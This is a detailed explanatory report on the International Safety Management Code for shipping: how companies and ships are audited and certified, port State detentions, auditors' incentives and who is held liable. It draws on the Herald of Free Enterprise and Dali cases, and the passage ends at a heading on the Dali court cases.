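The Code does not mention bow doors. A ferry company applying it to the problem that sank the Herald might write something like this.

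| Element | Procedure | Relevant part of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The assistant boatswain closes the doors. If the assistant boatswain is not at the controls ten minutes before departure, the boatswain closes them. | Sections 3 and 7 |
| Check | The loading officer stays until the doors are shut and locked, and has no bridge duties before then. The crew tests the indicator light on the bridge every day. | Sections 7 and 10 |
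| Report | The loading officer tells the master that the doors are secure. The master does not leave the berth without that message. If a ship sails without it, the master informs the DPA the same day. | Sections 5 and 9 |
| Record | The loading officer logs the time of closing before leaving the doors. | Definition of objective evidence |
| Review | The DPA sends every such report to all the company's ferries. Internal auditors watch a departure and compare the log with the sailing time. Directors decide on requests for equipment and record their reasons. | Sections 4, 9 and 12 |

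Under this procedure, a master who hears nothing about the doors stays in port, whereas the Herald's captain sailed. The company would also have to drop the rule that called the officer to the bridge too early, and allow time in the timetable for closing the doors. If the timetable doesn't change, crews will skip the check to save time.

Crews could ignore this procedure, as they ignored the company's 1984 directive. The Code also requires that each departure from it be reported and investigated, but people rarely report a shortcut that everyone takes.

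A company could also write one line, "all doors to be closed before departure", and argue that it has a procedure. A good auditor would ask who closes the doors and how the master knows they are closed, but the Code doesn't require the auditor to ask because it leaves the details to companies.

### What the Code leaves out

The Code sets no numerical limit on risk, such as a maximum tolerable chance of capsizing, and prescribes no method for calculating one. Two companies can assess the same hazard, disagree about which safeguards are appropriate, and both pass their audits.

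The ISM Code also has no general clause on management of change. It does require the Company to prepare people who move to new duties, and it requires authorised staff to approve changes to documents. But no clause requires the Company to reassess the risks before it alters a ship's equipment, moves the ship to another route or replaces the whole crew. The Scandinavian Star's new operator changed the ship's route and replaced its whole crew at the same time.

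The Code's objectives do not include safety culture, meaning the shared attitudes that determine how people behave when nobody is checking. The preamble does call commitment from the top the "cornerstone of good safety management", and adds that the attitudes and motivation of individuals determine the result. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency regards support for a safety culture as one of the Code's aims. The expert panel recommended making safety culture an explicit objective and adding a complaint procedure for reporting non-compliance.

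Auditors would find it hard to check compliance with a requirement about culture. The Code defines a non-conformity as a failure, shown by objective evidence, to fulfil "a specified requirement", and a bad attitude is hard to document. Auditors could much more easily prove that a company had no complaint procedure or had not assessed a change of route, so the case for adding requirements on these points is stronger.

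### Five sets of amendments and a resolution on cyber risk

IMO has amended the Code five times, in 2000, 2004, 2005, 2008 and 2013. The first three amendments took effect in 2002, 2006 and 2009.

The 2008 amendments, in force since July 2010, call for masters to review the safety management system periodically. They also revised the clauses on shipboard operations and critical equipment, and clarified that companies may exceed the twelve-month interval between internal audits only in exceptional circumstances, and by no more than three months.

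The 2013 amendments, which took effect in 2015, require the Company to crew each ship for "all aspects of maintaining safe operations on board", as well as meeting the official requirements on seafarers' qualifications. They also introduced the duty to check on contractors. IMO added footnotes citing its guidance on subjects such as near-miss reporting. The footnotes are not requirements, but the Company must still take the guidance into account.

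IMO dealt with cyber risk without amending the Code. In June 2017 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted resolution MSC.428(98), which affirms that an approved safety management system should take account of cyber risk. The resolution encouraged companies to comply by their first annual company audit after 1 January 2021. The reasoning is that the Code already requires a company to assess all identified risks, including an attack on a ship's navigation system. British surveyors now read the clause on risk that way. In 2025 the committee also endorsed work on a separate, voluntary cybersecurity code.

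### The revision due by 2028

Norway had proposed a comprehensive review of both the Code and its guidelines. The committee put the proposal on hold until the expert panel had reported, and in June 2025 it decided to revise only the guidelines and leave the Code unchanged. IMO will revise two sets of guidelines by 2028, one for the governments that enforce the Code and one for companies.

ICS supports that choice. It says the committee's discussions showed that the main problem was implementation, and that members widely regarded the Code as fit for purpose because its general goals can accommodate new technology. This argument is reasonable for digital manuals or cyber risk, which a broad duty already covers, but weaker for management of change, where the duty is only implied.

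An IMO sub-committee started work in July 2026. The themes ABS reports include:

- manuals that match the work people actually do on board;
- a stronger DPA, with direct access to top management "without qualification";
- a structured process for assessing risks before significant changes;
- recognition of digital safety management systems;
- measurement of safety performance, in addition to compliance checklists;
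- fatigue, and the prevention of violence and harassment.

IMO intends the guidelines to cover reporting of harassment, care for victims and protection against retaliation. The sub-committee is also considering lessons from the Dali, the container ship that struck a bridge in Baltimore in 2024.

The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), which represents shipowners, proposes letting flag States extend the deadline for an internal audit by a month for operational or safety reasons. It also proposes allowing more than three months to correct a fault in exceptional circumstances, such as when spare parts are unavailable. Extra time to wait for parts seems reasonable, provided the ship has a safe temporary arrangement. The audit extension is harder to justify, because the Code already allows three extra months in exceptional circumstances and "operational reasons" could cover almost any busy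 ship.

ICS also wants the guidelines to bar auditors from imposing requirements beyond those in the Code. This could weaken the new material on management of change. ABS thinks a formal requirement may emerge, but a company that failed an audit over management of change could reply that the Code does not require it. The auditor's best answer would be that companies must take IMO guidelines into account. IMO could settle the matter by amending the Code, but has decided not to for now.

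A correspondence group will report to the sub-committee's next session, in summer 2027. ABS expects draft amendments then, while DNV's *IMO III 12* (2026) puts them one session later. The Maritime Safety Committee meets before then, from 14 to 18 December 2026 according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so it will have no draft guidelines to approve at that session.

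## How are shipping companies audited, and how can they lose their certificate?

Auditors separately certify a shipping company's office, with a Document of Compliance (DOC), and each of its ships, with a Safety Management Certificate (SMC). A ship's SMC is valid only if the company holds a valid DOC for that type of ship, according to the *Guidelines for the Port State Control Officer on the ISM Code* (2025) from the Paris MoU, an agreement under which 27 countries coordinate their inspections of foreign ships.

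If one ship is badly run, the flag State can withdraw that ship's SMC and let the rest of the fleet keep trading. If it withdraws the company's DOC, the ISM Code requires it to withdraw every associated SMC as well, even for ships with no faults of their own. Every ship relies on the company's office for crew, spare parts and help in an emergency, so a failure there puts the whole fleet at risk.

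Each flag State issues a company its own DOC for the ships under its flag, according to *Annex B* (2025), a draft notice on ISM audits from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency. A company with British and Panamanian ships therefore holds two, and Panama could withdraw its DOC while the British one remained valid, although both cover the same managers.

### The audit calendar

A new company hasn't operated any ships yet, so it can't show that its safety management system works. The Code therefore allows interim certificates. An interim DOC lasts up to twelve months, and the company must plan to have the full system running by the time the certificate expires. An interim SMC lasts up to six months, or up to twelve in special cases. Ships also get an interim SMC when they change flag or move to a new company.

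Full certificates, which last up to five years, require at least three months' evidence from both the office and the ships.

The table follows an invented company, Calder Shipping, which starts with two bulk carriers, the *Alder* and the *Birch*, and adds a third, the *Cedar*, two years later.

| Date | Calder's office | *Alder* and *Birch* | *Cedar* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Interim DOC | Interim SMCs | Not yet in the fleet |
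| June 2027 | Initial audit, then a full DOC from 1 July | Initial audits, then full SMCs from 1 July | |
| 1 April to 1 October each year from 2028 | Annual audit | | |
| 1 March 2029 | | | Interim SMC |
| August 2029 | | | Initial audit, then a full SMC |
| July 2029 to July 2030 | | One intermediate audit each | |
| August 2031 to August 2032 | | | Intermediate audit |
| April to July 2032 | Renewal audit, before the DOC expires | Renewal audits, before the SMCs expire | |
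| May to August 2034 | | | Renewal audit |

The annual audit can take place up to three months before or after the anniversary of the DOC, and a renewal audit up to three months before it expires. If the *Cedar* were an oil tanker, Calder would also need its DOC to cover tankers before the ship could get an SMC.

An external auditor visits Calder's office every year, but the *Alder* could go three years without an external audit. Flag States can order extra intermediate audits, and IMO suggests this may be necessary while a system is new or if earlier findings were worrying. Between external audits, checks on the ship come from Calder's internal auditors and from inspectors in the ports it visits.

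The audits are short. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency suggests allowing six to eight hours for the annual audit of a company that runs cargo ships, so an auditor may have one working day to judge how an office has managed safety for a year. It suggests six to ten hours for the intermediate audit of a cargo ship. For passenger ships and their companies, it allows up to 24 hours for each audit. These times are only indicative.

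IMO allows auditors to use remote audits for a company's office and for some checks on ships, but a remote audit should not fully replace an initial, intermediate, renewal or additional audit on board. In an emergency such as a pandemic, a flag State may temporarily accept a remote audit instead, and the resulting certificate can last no more than six months.

### One audit, from manual to closure

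Suppose the *Alder* is due for its intermediate audit in October 2029. Calder applies to the recognized organization that certifies it, and the organization appoints a lead auditor.

The auditor first reads Calder's safety manual. If the manual doesn't meet the Code, the audit has to wait until the company corrects it. The auditor also reads the ship's accident reports and inspection records, and learns that a port inspector found a seized fire damper in the spring. That is a reason to spend more time on firefighting equipment.

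The auditor then agrees a plan and a date with the company. This is practical because people have to be available for interviews, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency advises against auditing a ship in dry dock or during a crew change. But the advance notice also gives Calder time to tidy its records.

On the day, the auditor holds an opening meeting with the managers and senior officers to explain how the audit will work and when the closing meeting will be. In the interviews that follow, the auditor asks a junior engineer how to start the emergency fire pump, which supplies water if a fire disables the main pumps in the engine room. The engineer explains it well and adds that the crew tests the pump every Monday, as the manual requires.

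The auditor cannot read every record, so they pick twelve weeks from the past year and look for the pump test records. Three are missing. The engineer says the ship was busy in port on those days. The auditor asks the crew to start the pump, and it works.

Under IMO's guidelines, auditors should review all their evidence before grading their findings. The grades, from least to most serious, are observation, non-conformity and major non-conformity. An observation is a statement of fact backed by evidence. A major non-conformity poses a serious threat or shows that the company is not applying a requirement systematically. The auditor explains the findings to the managers at a closing meeting, and the lead auditor is responsible for the accuracy of the written report.

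Calder has to decide how to correct the fault. The auditor can reject an inadequate plan but does not write one, because the company is supposed to manage its own safety. Calder and the auditor agree on a deadline, normally no more than three months away, and the auditor closes the finding after seeing evidence that the correction worked.

### The same fault, graded twice

In October 2029, the auditor grades the missed tests on the *Alder* as an ordinary non-conformity, often called a minor one. The crew broke the company's own rule and the Code's requirement to test standby equipment regularly, but they missed only three tests, and the pump works. The ship keeps its SMC and sails that evening.

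Calder sends the *Alder* a circular reminding the crew to test the pump. Two months later, Calder sends the auditor a complete set of test records, and the auditor closes the finding.

At Calder's annual office audit in June 2030, the auditor asks for the pump records of all three ships. All three have missed tests, and the *Alder* started missing them again in February. The ships' monthly reports to the office showed this, but nobody there read them.

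The fault is still a missed pump test, but the auditor now has grounds to call it a major non-conformity because the evidence suggests that the office does not check whether its ships carry out critical tests. IMO also says that auditors may treat a failure to take adequate corrective action, including action to prevent a repeat, as a major non-conformity, and the circular did nothing to prevent a repeat.

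A single ship can also receive the higher grade without a history of problems. If the *Alder*'s pump had failed to start in 2029, the crew might have had no water to fight an engine-room fire, and the auditor could have recorded a serious threat straight away.

A major finding on board normally keeps the ship in port until the crew removes the immediate danger. The auditor can then downgrade the finding, agree a plan for the remaining work and return to check it. A major finding in the office puts the DOC at risk, and all three ships depend on that document.

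The guidelines use the word "may", so much depends on the auditor's judgment. Another auditor could have recorded three non-conformities in June 2030, one for each ship, and given Calder three more months. Either decision would be defensible under the guidelines.

### How a company loses its DOC

Under the Code, the flag State should withdraw a DOC if the company does not ask for its annual audit or if there is evidence of a major non-conformity. In practice, a company that acts quickly can usually have a major non-conformity downgraded before it loses its DOC. Under IMO's guidelines, failing to correct even ordinary non-conformities may also affect a certificate's validity.

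A company that has lost its DOC should not be able to continue operating by keeping its ships away from the flag State. The Paris MoU tells inspectors who find an expired or withdrawn DOC to make sure that the ship does not operate until the flag State reissues the DOC. If a ship lost its SMC because of faults serious enough for detention, the flag State should not let it start over with an interim certificate, and the new SMC should keep the old expiry date.

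Under the draft British notice, a ship that has been shut down for more than three months also loses its SMC and has to start again with an interim audit. The crew may have left, and records from before the shutdown are little help in judging how the ship would operate now.

Withdrawing a DOC would stop the *Cedar* because of what managers failed to do about the *Alder*, and for a ferry company it could cut off an island. A flag State therefore has good reasons to try something narrower first, either ordering an additional audit of the office or withdrawing one ship's SMC.

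It is hard to tell how often flag States withdraw a company's Document of Compliance (DOC). The annual statistics of the Tokyo MOU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris MOU, break down inspections, deficiencies and detentions by flag, ship type and certifying body, but they include no table of withdrawn DOCs. An owner whose manager loses its DOC can also hand the ships to another manager, which can apply for interim certificates. This is fair to an owner who hired a bad manager in good faith, but it can also let an owner who refused to pay for repairs avoid the consequences.

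### Inspectors in port

Port State control is the main outside check on auditing and certification. An inspector who boards a foreign ship first checks its certificates and general condition, and needs "clear grounds" to inspect it in more detail. One such ground is a fault that suggests the safety management system is not working.

The Paris MoU leaves verifying compliance with the ISM Code to the flag State and the company, so the inspectors do not audit the system themselves. It discourages them from studying a ship's safety manual, partly because they could read the manuals of some ships and not others. They have to infer problems in the system from the faults they find. A broken lamp may only mean that a bulb failed last night, but a fire door that has been jammed for months suggests that nobody inspected it, or that the crew reported it and the office did nothing.

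According to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), several faults in one area, such as firefighting or lifesaving equipment, mean that either the safety management system does not cover that area properly or the crew is not following it.

In the Paris region, the inspector marks each fault of this kind as "ISM related" and records one overall ISM deficiency. The next step depends on how serious the faults are.

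| What the inspector finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| Faults that do not point to a failure of the safety management system | The crew must correct them, but the inspector records no ISM deficiency. |
| At least one ISM-related fault, none serious enough for detention | The inspector looks at the ship in more detail. The company has three months to correct its system. |
| Several lesser faults that together show a serious failure | The inspector detains the ship. The flag State must audit its safety management before it can leave. |
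| One ISM-related fault serious enough for detention | The same. |

A company whose ship is detained must correct its safety management system as well as repair the listed faults. After releasing the ship, the port authority gives the company three months to make the correction. A later inspection covers the same areas, and the inspector can detain the ship again if the correction has not worked.

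Some certificate problems lead to detention without any such reasoning. They include a missing or expired SMC, an overdue intermediate audit, and a DOC that does not cover the type of ship.

These rules have two weak points. Before releasing a detained ship, the inspector checks that the flag State's audit took place but should not assess the report's contents. IMO also allows recognized organizations to carry out these additional audits, so the organization that missed the problem may be the one that clears the ship.

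Paris inspectors should also not consider ISM compliance if the ship has only an interim SMC. It would be unfair to expect a new operator to have everything running, but new operators can be dangerous. The Scandinavian Star had been on its route for six days, and under today's rules such a ship would normally have an interim certificate. Inspectors could still detain it over its alarms or its untrained crew, but not for a failure of safety management.

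IMO revised its worldwide procedures for port inspections in late 2025. The Bahamas Maritime Authority tells shipowners in *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026) that the stages of an inspection remain the same, but inspectors will be much less tolerant of "paper compliance", where the documents are in order but the crew cannot do what the documents describe.

### Detentions and bans in 2025

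The figures below come from Paris MoU (2026), the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, and *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU*, a summary by IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors.

| 2025 | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Inspections that found deficiencies | 9,879 | 23,230 |
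| Detentions | 688 | 1,255 |
| Detentions as a share of inspections | 4.18% | 3.53% |
| ISM deficiencies as a share of all deficiencies | 4.5% | 1.48% |

The Paris region's detention rate rose slightly from 4.03% in 2024, while the Tokyo region's fell from 3.71%. The Black Sea region's rate reached 6.78%, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

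None of these rates describes the average ship, because authorities choose many ships for inspection based on risk. High-risk ships accounted for 41% of Tokyo's inspections. The gap between the two ISM shares may reflect how inspectors record faults, so it is not good evidence that ships in Europe are worse managed.

ISM deficiencies are a small share of all deficiencies but a common reason for detention. In the Tokyo region, inspectors recorded 200 general ISM deficiencies serious enough for detention, about one for every six detentions. Only faults in fixed fire-extinguishing systems were more common, with 215. Another 104 ISM deficiencies came under the separate heading for maintenance of the ship and its equipment. The Tokyo MOU says the number of ISM-related detentions has been high for years.

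Detentions under the Tokyo MOU rose from 725 in 2022 to 1,334 in 2023. The MOU's own report shows that these figures cover detentions for every cause, although ABS presents them as detentions over maintenance. Inspections also rose in 2023, but by a much smaller percentage.

Some ships return to service and fail inspection again. In 2025 the Tokyo authorities listed 52 ships that they had detained at least three times within twelve months. The Paris countries can ban such a ship from their ports, and they also use this power against ships that sail despite a detention order. They issued 19 bans in 2025, more than in the previous few years.

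Herdzik, a marine engineering lecturer, points out in *Remarks on the Evaluation of the Correct Implementation of the ISM Code* (2026) that substandard ships banned from one region can still trade in regions that tolerate them. Coastal states also have difficulty checking a ship that passes through their waters without calling at a port.

Most of these penalties fall on the ship, but the Tokyo authorities have begun to rate companies too. After a trial in 2025, they decided to publish lists of high-performing and under-performing companies every three months from January 2026. Charterers can check these lists even if they would never read a company's safety manual.

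### The company chooses and pays its auditor

A company normally applies for its own audit. If the flag State has authorised several recognized organizations, the company can choose between them, and it pays the one it chooses. If an auditor grades Calder's missed pump tests as a major non-conformity, Calder may be delayed by a day and the auditor's employer may lose a client.

IMO tries to protect auditors' independence by separating certifiers from consultants and giving the lead auditor the final say over the findings. But the auditor's employer still has an interest in keeping the client.

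Herdzik describes shipowners who looked for more "friendly" classification societies. He thinks the formation of IACS, the societies' association, partly stopped this. He also says companies stage activity for auditors, for example by recording training that never happened, which he considers fairly common and hard to detect. Some chief engineers are pressured to report inspections that nobody carried out. He draws on his own observations and on conversations with ship's engineers, many of them former students, so his account is good evidence that these things happen but not of how often.

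### The Gujarat experiment

Better evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to choose and pay a private firm to do a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

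The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the existing rules. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, without telling the auditors which ones;
- in the second year, they also linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

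Under the existing rules, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%.

Auditors working under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between plants). The type of audit stayed the same, so the improvement came from changing how auditors got their work, pay and feedback.

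Ship safety auditors face a similar temptation, since a client can switch to another auditor. The experiment is a good reason to distrust the shipping arrangement, but it doesn't show how inaccurate ISM audits are, because many of Gujarat's auditors were small firms with little reputation to lose, while a large classification society has more at stake than one client's fee.

Repeat checks would also be harder to interpret at sea. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare two numbers, but two ISM auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, and a crew may have corrected its habits by the second visit. Repeat checks would work best on matters of fact, such as whether a ship's maintenance records match the running hours on its machinery, or whether a crew can carry out a drill that an auditor recently passed.

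The experiment also doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Shipping could not easily adopt the whole package. Gujarat had one regulator, but shipping has many flag States that compete for ships. A flag State that assigned auditors at random might lose shipowners to one that didn't.

### The case for recognized organizations

Classification societies can reply that they have surveyors in ports around the world and technical knowledge that many flag States lack. The flag State also remains responsible for the work they do on its behalf, and IACS requires its members to have outside bodies audit their quality systems.

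The Paris and Tokyo authorities also rate recognized organizations, including classification societies, on their inspection records. In 2025 the Paris MoU rated 31 organizations and placed only a few in the lowest category. It uses these ratings to help decide how risky a ship is, so an owner who chooses a lax certifier can expect more attention from port inspectors.

The *PSC Annual Report 2025* from IRClass, the Indian classification society, shows how a society can use such information. IRClass sometimes issues only the company's DOC, or a single certificate for a ship, while another society surveys the hull and machinery. Detentions of ships in this group fell from 19 in 2024 to 8 in 2025, and IRClass says its monitoring and prompt communication helped. This is the society's own account, and the numbers are too small to establish the cause.

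The Tokyo figures offer better support for the large societies. In 2025, port authorities held DNV responsible for 12 detentions in 7,914 inspections, and Union Bureau of Shipping, a much smaller organization, responsible for 12 in only 225. These figures cover all the safety certificates that an organization issues, not just its ISM audits, and small organizations may attract older ships. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that certifiers paid by their clients are not all equally lax, and that an owner who wants a lax one can find it.

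Britain avoids much of the problem by having a government body, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, carry out ISM audits. The agency may delegate the office audit if British ships are only a small part of a company's fleet, but never if the fleet includes a passenger ship. Flag States with thousands of ships and few surveyors would struggle to copy this.

According to ICS, IMO's expert panel recommended stronger oversight of recognized organizations, with feedback and reporting, and suggested provisions for flag States to give ISM audits and other statutory work to different organizations. A classification society would then be less likely to audit the management of a ship whose hull and machinery it also certifies. ICS supports closer oversight and, in its draft text, asks flag States to check periodically that recognized organizations are doing the work properly.

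That wording would allow repeat checks similar to Gujarat's. A flag State could send its own auditors to a random sample of ships within weeks of their ISM audits and compare the findings, without changing who pays for the original audit. The State would have to pay for the extra visits. If its auditors kept finding obvious faults that one organization had missed, the State could withdraw that organization's authority to certify the State's ships.

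## Who is held responsible when a certified company fails?

When a flag State withdraws a company's Document of Compliance (DOC), the company's ships stop, but the withdrawal does not send anyone to prison or compensate the people who were hurt. Criminal and civil courts handle punishment and compensation, and they apply different tests.

| Kind of accountability | Who answers | What an authority or claimant must show | Usual result |
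|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the right to operate | The company and its ships | A major non-conformity or a missed audit | Withdrawn certificates, detained ships |
| Criminal liability of the company | The company | An offence that the law attributes to the company, beyond reasonable doubt | A fine |
| Personal liability of managers and officers | A director, superintendent, designated person ashore (DPA) or master | That this person committed an offence | A fine or prison |
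| Civil liability | The owner and often the manager, usually through their insurers | A loss caused by negligence or an unseaworthy ship, on the balance of probabilities | Compensation, often up to a legal limit |

### Why the case against P&O European Ferries collapsed

P&O took over the company that ran the Herald of Free Enterprise shortly before the ferry capsized, and later renamed the company P&O European Ferries. In 1989 prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven people, ranging from the assistant boatswain to directors, with manslaughter.

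The company argued that a company could not be charged with manslaughter under English law. Mr Justice Turner ruled in 1990 that it could, but the prosecution still had to meet the "identification" test. Under that test, a court treats the acts and thoughts of the few people who control a company, its "directing mind", as the company's own. At least one of those people had to be personally guilty of manslaughter, and the prosecution could not combine the failings of several managers to prove the company's guilt.

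In October 1990 the judge told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. The prosecution had not produced enough evidence that any of them had ignored a risk that would have been obvious to someone in that job. It then dropped the case against the other two.

Many people struggled to accept the acquittal because the public inquiry had found sloppiness at every level of the company. But knowledge of the earlier sailings with open doors was scattered among its managers and captains, and the identification test favoured a company with such confused responsibilities.

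Small firms were easier to convict. In 1994 OLL Ltd, which ran an outdoor activity centre, became the first English company convicted of manslaughter, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Its managing director, who went to prison, was closely involved in running the centre, so the court could treat his guilt as the company's.

### The test since 2008

Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008, a company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care to the person who died. Senior management's part must be a substantial element in that breach. Senior managers are people with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to run them.

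Prosecutors can now combine the failings of several senior managers to make a case against the company, even if none of the managers is personally guilty. The jury must consider whether the company broke health and safety law. It may also consider whether the company's attitudes, policies or accepted practices encouraged the breach, so evidence that everyone ignored a written procedure can count against the company.

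Under this test, a conviction in the Herald case would have been more likely, but not certain. A prosecutor could have relied on the rule that called the loading officer to the bridge too early, the missing instructions about the doors and the refusal to fit indicators, but would still have had to prove that the people behind those decisions were senior enough and that the failure was gross.

The Act creates no offence for individuals, so prosecutors must charge them under the ordinary law of manslaughter. It covers deaths in the UK and its territorial waters, and on British-registered ships elsewhere. If a London company manages a Panama-registered ship and a sailor is killed aboard in mid-Atlantic, the Act does not normally apply.

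### Penalties under Britain's new ISM regulations

Breaking the ISM Code is itself an offence in Britain, so prosecutors can bring charges even if nobody has died. The government consulted on new regulations in July and August 2025 and received three responses. The regulations took effect on 31 March 2026, according to the UK Government's *MGN 708(M) Guidance on the merchant shipping international safety management regulations* (2026).

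The UK's 2026 safety management regulations for shipping change little for companies that already comply. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations* (2026) says that most of the offences repeat those of 2014 and that the new offence is falsifying documents. The penalties below come from the January 2026 draft of the UK Government's *The Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2026* (2026).

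| Who | Main offences | Maximum penalty in the higher courts |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Breaking the Code, or operating a ship without a valid DOC | Unlimited fine |
| The master | Not operating the ship in line with its safety management system, or sailing without a Safety Management Certificate | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |
| The DPA | Not monitoring the ship, not taking the steps needed to make sure it follows the system, or not ensuring proper provision for its crew, equipment and maintenance | The same |
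| Anyone | Forging a certificate, or knowingly or recklessly giving an auditor false information | Six months in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |

The Code gives the DPA no power to spend money, yet the draft would make it a crime for the DPA to fail to ensure that a ship is properly crewed and maintained. Accused people would have a defence if they could show that they took all reasonable steps, so a DPA whose company refuses to pay for a repair has good reason to put the request in writing and keep the reply.

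The draft puts no separate duty on directors. But under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, prosecutors can charge a director if the company committed an offence with the director's consent or connivance, or because of the director's neglect. They would have to prove this, whereas the DPA has a duty simply by holding the post.

The draft also requires the authority to let a company put its case before suspending or cancelling its DOC, unless safety or pollution concerns are urgent. A company that disagrees with an audit result can take the dispute to an arbitrator.

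### Seaworthiness, limits and insurance

Most cargo claims come under the international Hague or Hague-Visby Rules, which require a carrier to use "due diligence" to make a ship seaworthy before it sails. A ship with a sound hull can still be unseaworthy if its crew is badly trained or its instructions are poor.

A fire destroyed the cargo of the car carrier *Eurasian Dream* in Sharjah in July 1998. It started while dockworkers were refuelling and jump-starting vehicles on board. The rules normally protect a carrier from claims for fire, but in 2002 Mr Justice Cresswell held that this carrier had lost that protection because the ship was unseaworthy and the carrier had not used due diligence. The master and crew knew too little about the dangers of car carriers, and some of the safety equipment was inadequate. The ship had plenty of manuals, but much of the material was irrelevant or out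 of date, and none of it dealt adequately with fires on car carriers. The ISM Code did not yet bind such ships, so the judge applied the older duty of seaworthiness.

Shipowners can usually limit what they pay for an accident to a sum fixed by law, even if the damage is far greater. Under an international convention of 1957, an owner lost this right if the accident involved its "actual fault or privity", meaning roughly that the owner was personally at fault or knew of the problem. A 1976 convention raised the limits but made them harder to exceed. The claimant now has to prove that the owner personally intended the loss, or was reckless and knew that such a loss would probably result.

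Before the Code's 1998 deadline, the Norwegian liability insurer Gard warned that ignoring a safety management system could weaken an owner's defence to cargo claims, right to limit liability and insurance. It added that an owner who follows a good system may find claims easier to defend. The warning appears in *International Safety Management Code (ISM Code)*, which is dated 2009 but was written before the deadline.

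Insurance can also depend on what the owner knew. Under Britain's Marine Insurance Act 1906, an insurer that covers a ship for a set period does not have to pay for a loss caused by unseaworthiness if the owner knowingly sent the ship to sea in that state. If the cover applies, the insurer pays most of the claim. Shipowners' liability clubs share very large claims with one another and with reinsurers, so careful owners pay part of the claims against careless ones.

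### Safety records as evidence

A safety management system produces the kind of evidence that was missing in the P&O case. It records who is responsible for each task, and its reports and audit findings are dated. If a crew reports a faulty alarm in March and the ship burns in June, a lawyer can find out who read the report and what they did about it.

A warning from the DPA that reaches a director may help to prove that the director knew of the danger. If the DPA never passed the warning on, the directors can deny knowing, but the company then has to explain why its system failed.

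Some people worry that the risk of legal liability leads companies to record less. A manager who expects a court to read near-miss reports may ask for fewer of them, or phone the office instead of writing. A company may also send its accident investigations through lawyers to keep them confidential, so crews on other ships may never learn what went wrong.

Whether having few records helps a company depends partly on who has to prove what. In a cargo claim over an unseaworthy ship, the carrier has to prove due diligence, which is very difficult without maintenance and training records. A DPA charged under the British regulations also needs records. But under the 1976 limitation convention, the claimant has to prove what the owner knew, so an owner is safer if its directors received nothing in writing. The worry about missing records is therefore most convincing for warnings to directors. It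 is less convincing for routine logs, because an auditor would notice if they were missing.

Owners have less to gain from silence under American law. Under the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, once claimants show that negligence or unseaworthiness caused the loss, the owner must prove that it had no "privity or knowledge" of the fault. That rule is at issue in the largest recent case against a certified shipping company.

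### The Dali and the Baltimore bridge

Grace Ocean owned the *Dali*, a Singapore-flagged container ship, and Synergy, a ship manager, crewed and operated it. On 26 March 2024 the ship lost electrical power twice while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not prosecute, traced the first blackout to a loose wire. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), a badly placed label had stopped the wire from going fully into its connector. When the connection failed, the ship lost its steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pump, and the engine shut down. The crew restored power after 58 seconds. Power would have returned in about ten seconds if the circuit breakers had been set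 to automatic, but Synergy had not told crews which setting to use.

The second blackout came about a minute later and had a different cause. The two generators in use were getting their fuel from a "flushing pump", which was meant for cleaning the pipes during maintenance. The pump had no backup and did not restart by itself after the first blackout, so the generators lost fuel pressure. The same weakness had caused a blackout in port the day before.

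The NTSB called Synergy's oversight inadequate because the company had not stopped crews from using the pump in this way on the *Dali* and at least one other ship. Because this happened on more than one ship, it is hard to blame on one careless engineer. However, the NTSB's statement of probable cause names the loose wire and not the oversight. It lists the ship's closeness to the bridge, the bridge's poor protection and the failure to warn the workers as contributing factors.

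The *Dali*'s certificates seem to have been in order. Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority said after the collision that the ship's structural and equipment certificates were valid and that it had passed two foreign port inspections in 2023. The NTSB's summary of its findings mentions no lapse in the ship's Safety Management Certificate or Synergy's Document of Compliance, which were also required.

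A safety management auditor could hardly have found the loose wire, because the ship had thousands of similar connectors. Specialists found it only at the end of April, after two more blackouts. The problem with the pump would have been easier to find. An auditor could have asked an engineer which pump fed the generators and what would happen to it in a blackout, though only an auditor who knew fuel systems would have seen the problem.

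The NTSB also said the ISM Code lacked parts of the safety management model used in commercial aviation. In November 2025 it recommended that the US Coast Guard propose a revision to IMO, which had decided five months earlier to leave the Code unchanged. The NTSB also recommended that Synergy write procedures on the pump and the breakers and check that crews followed them. Synergy had kept its right to do business after the disaster and was still operating a fleet.

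### The court cases over the Dali

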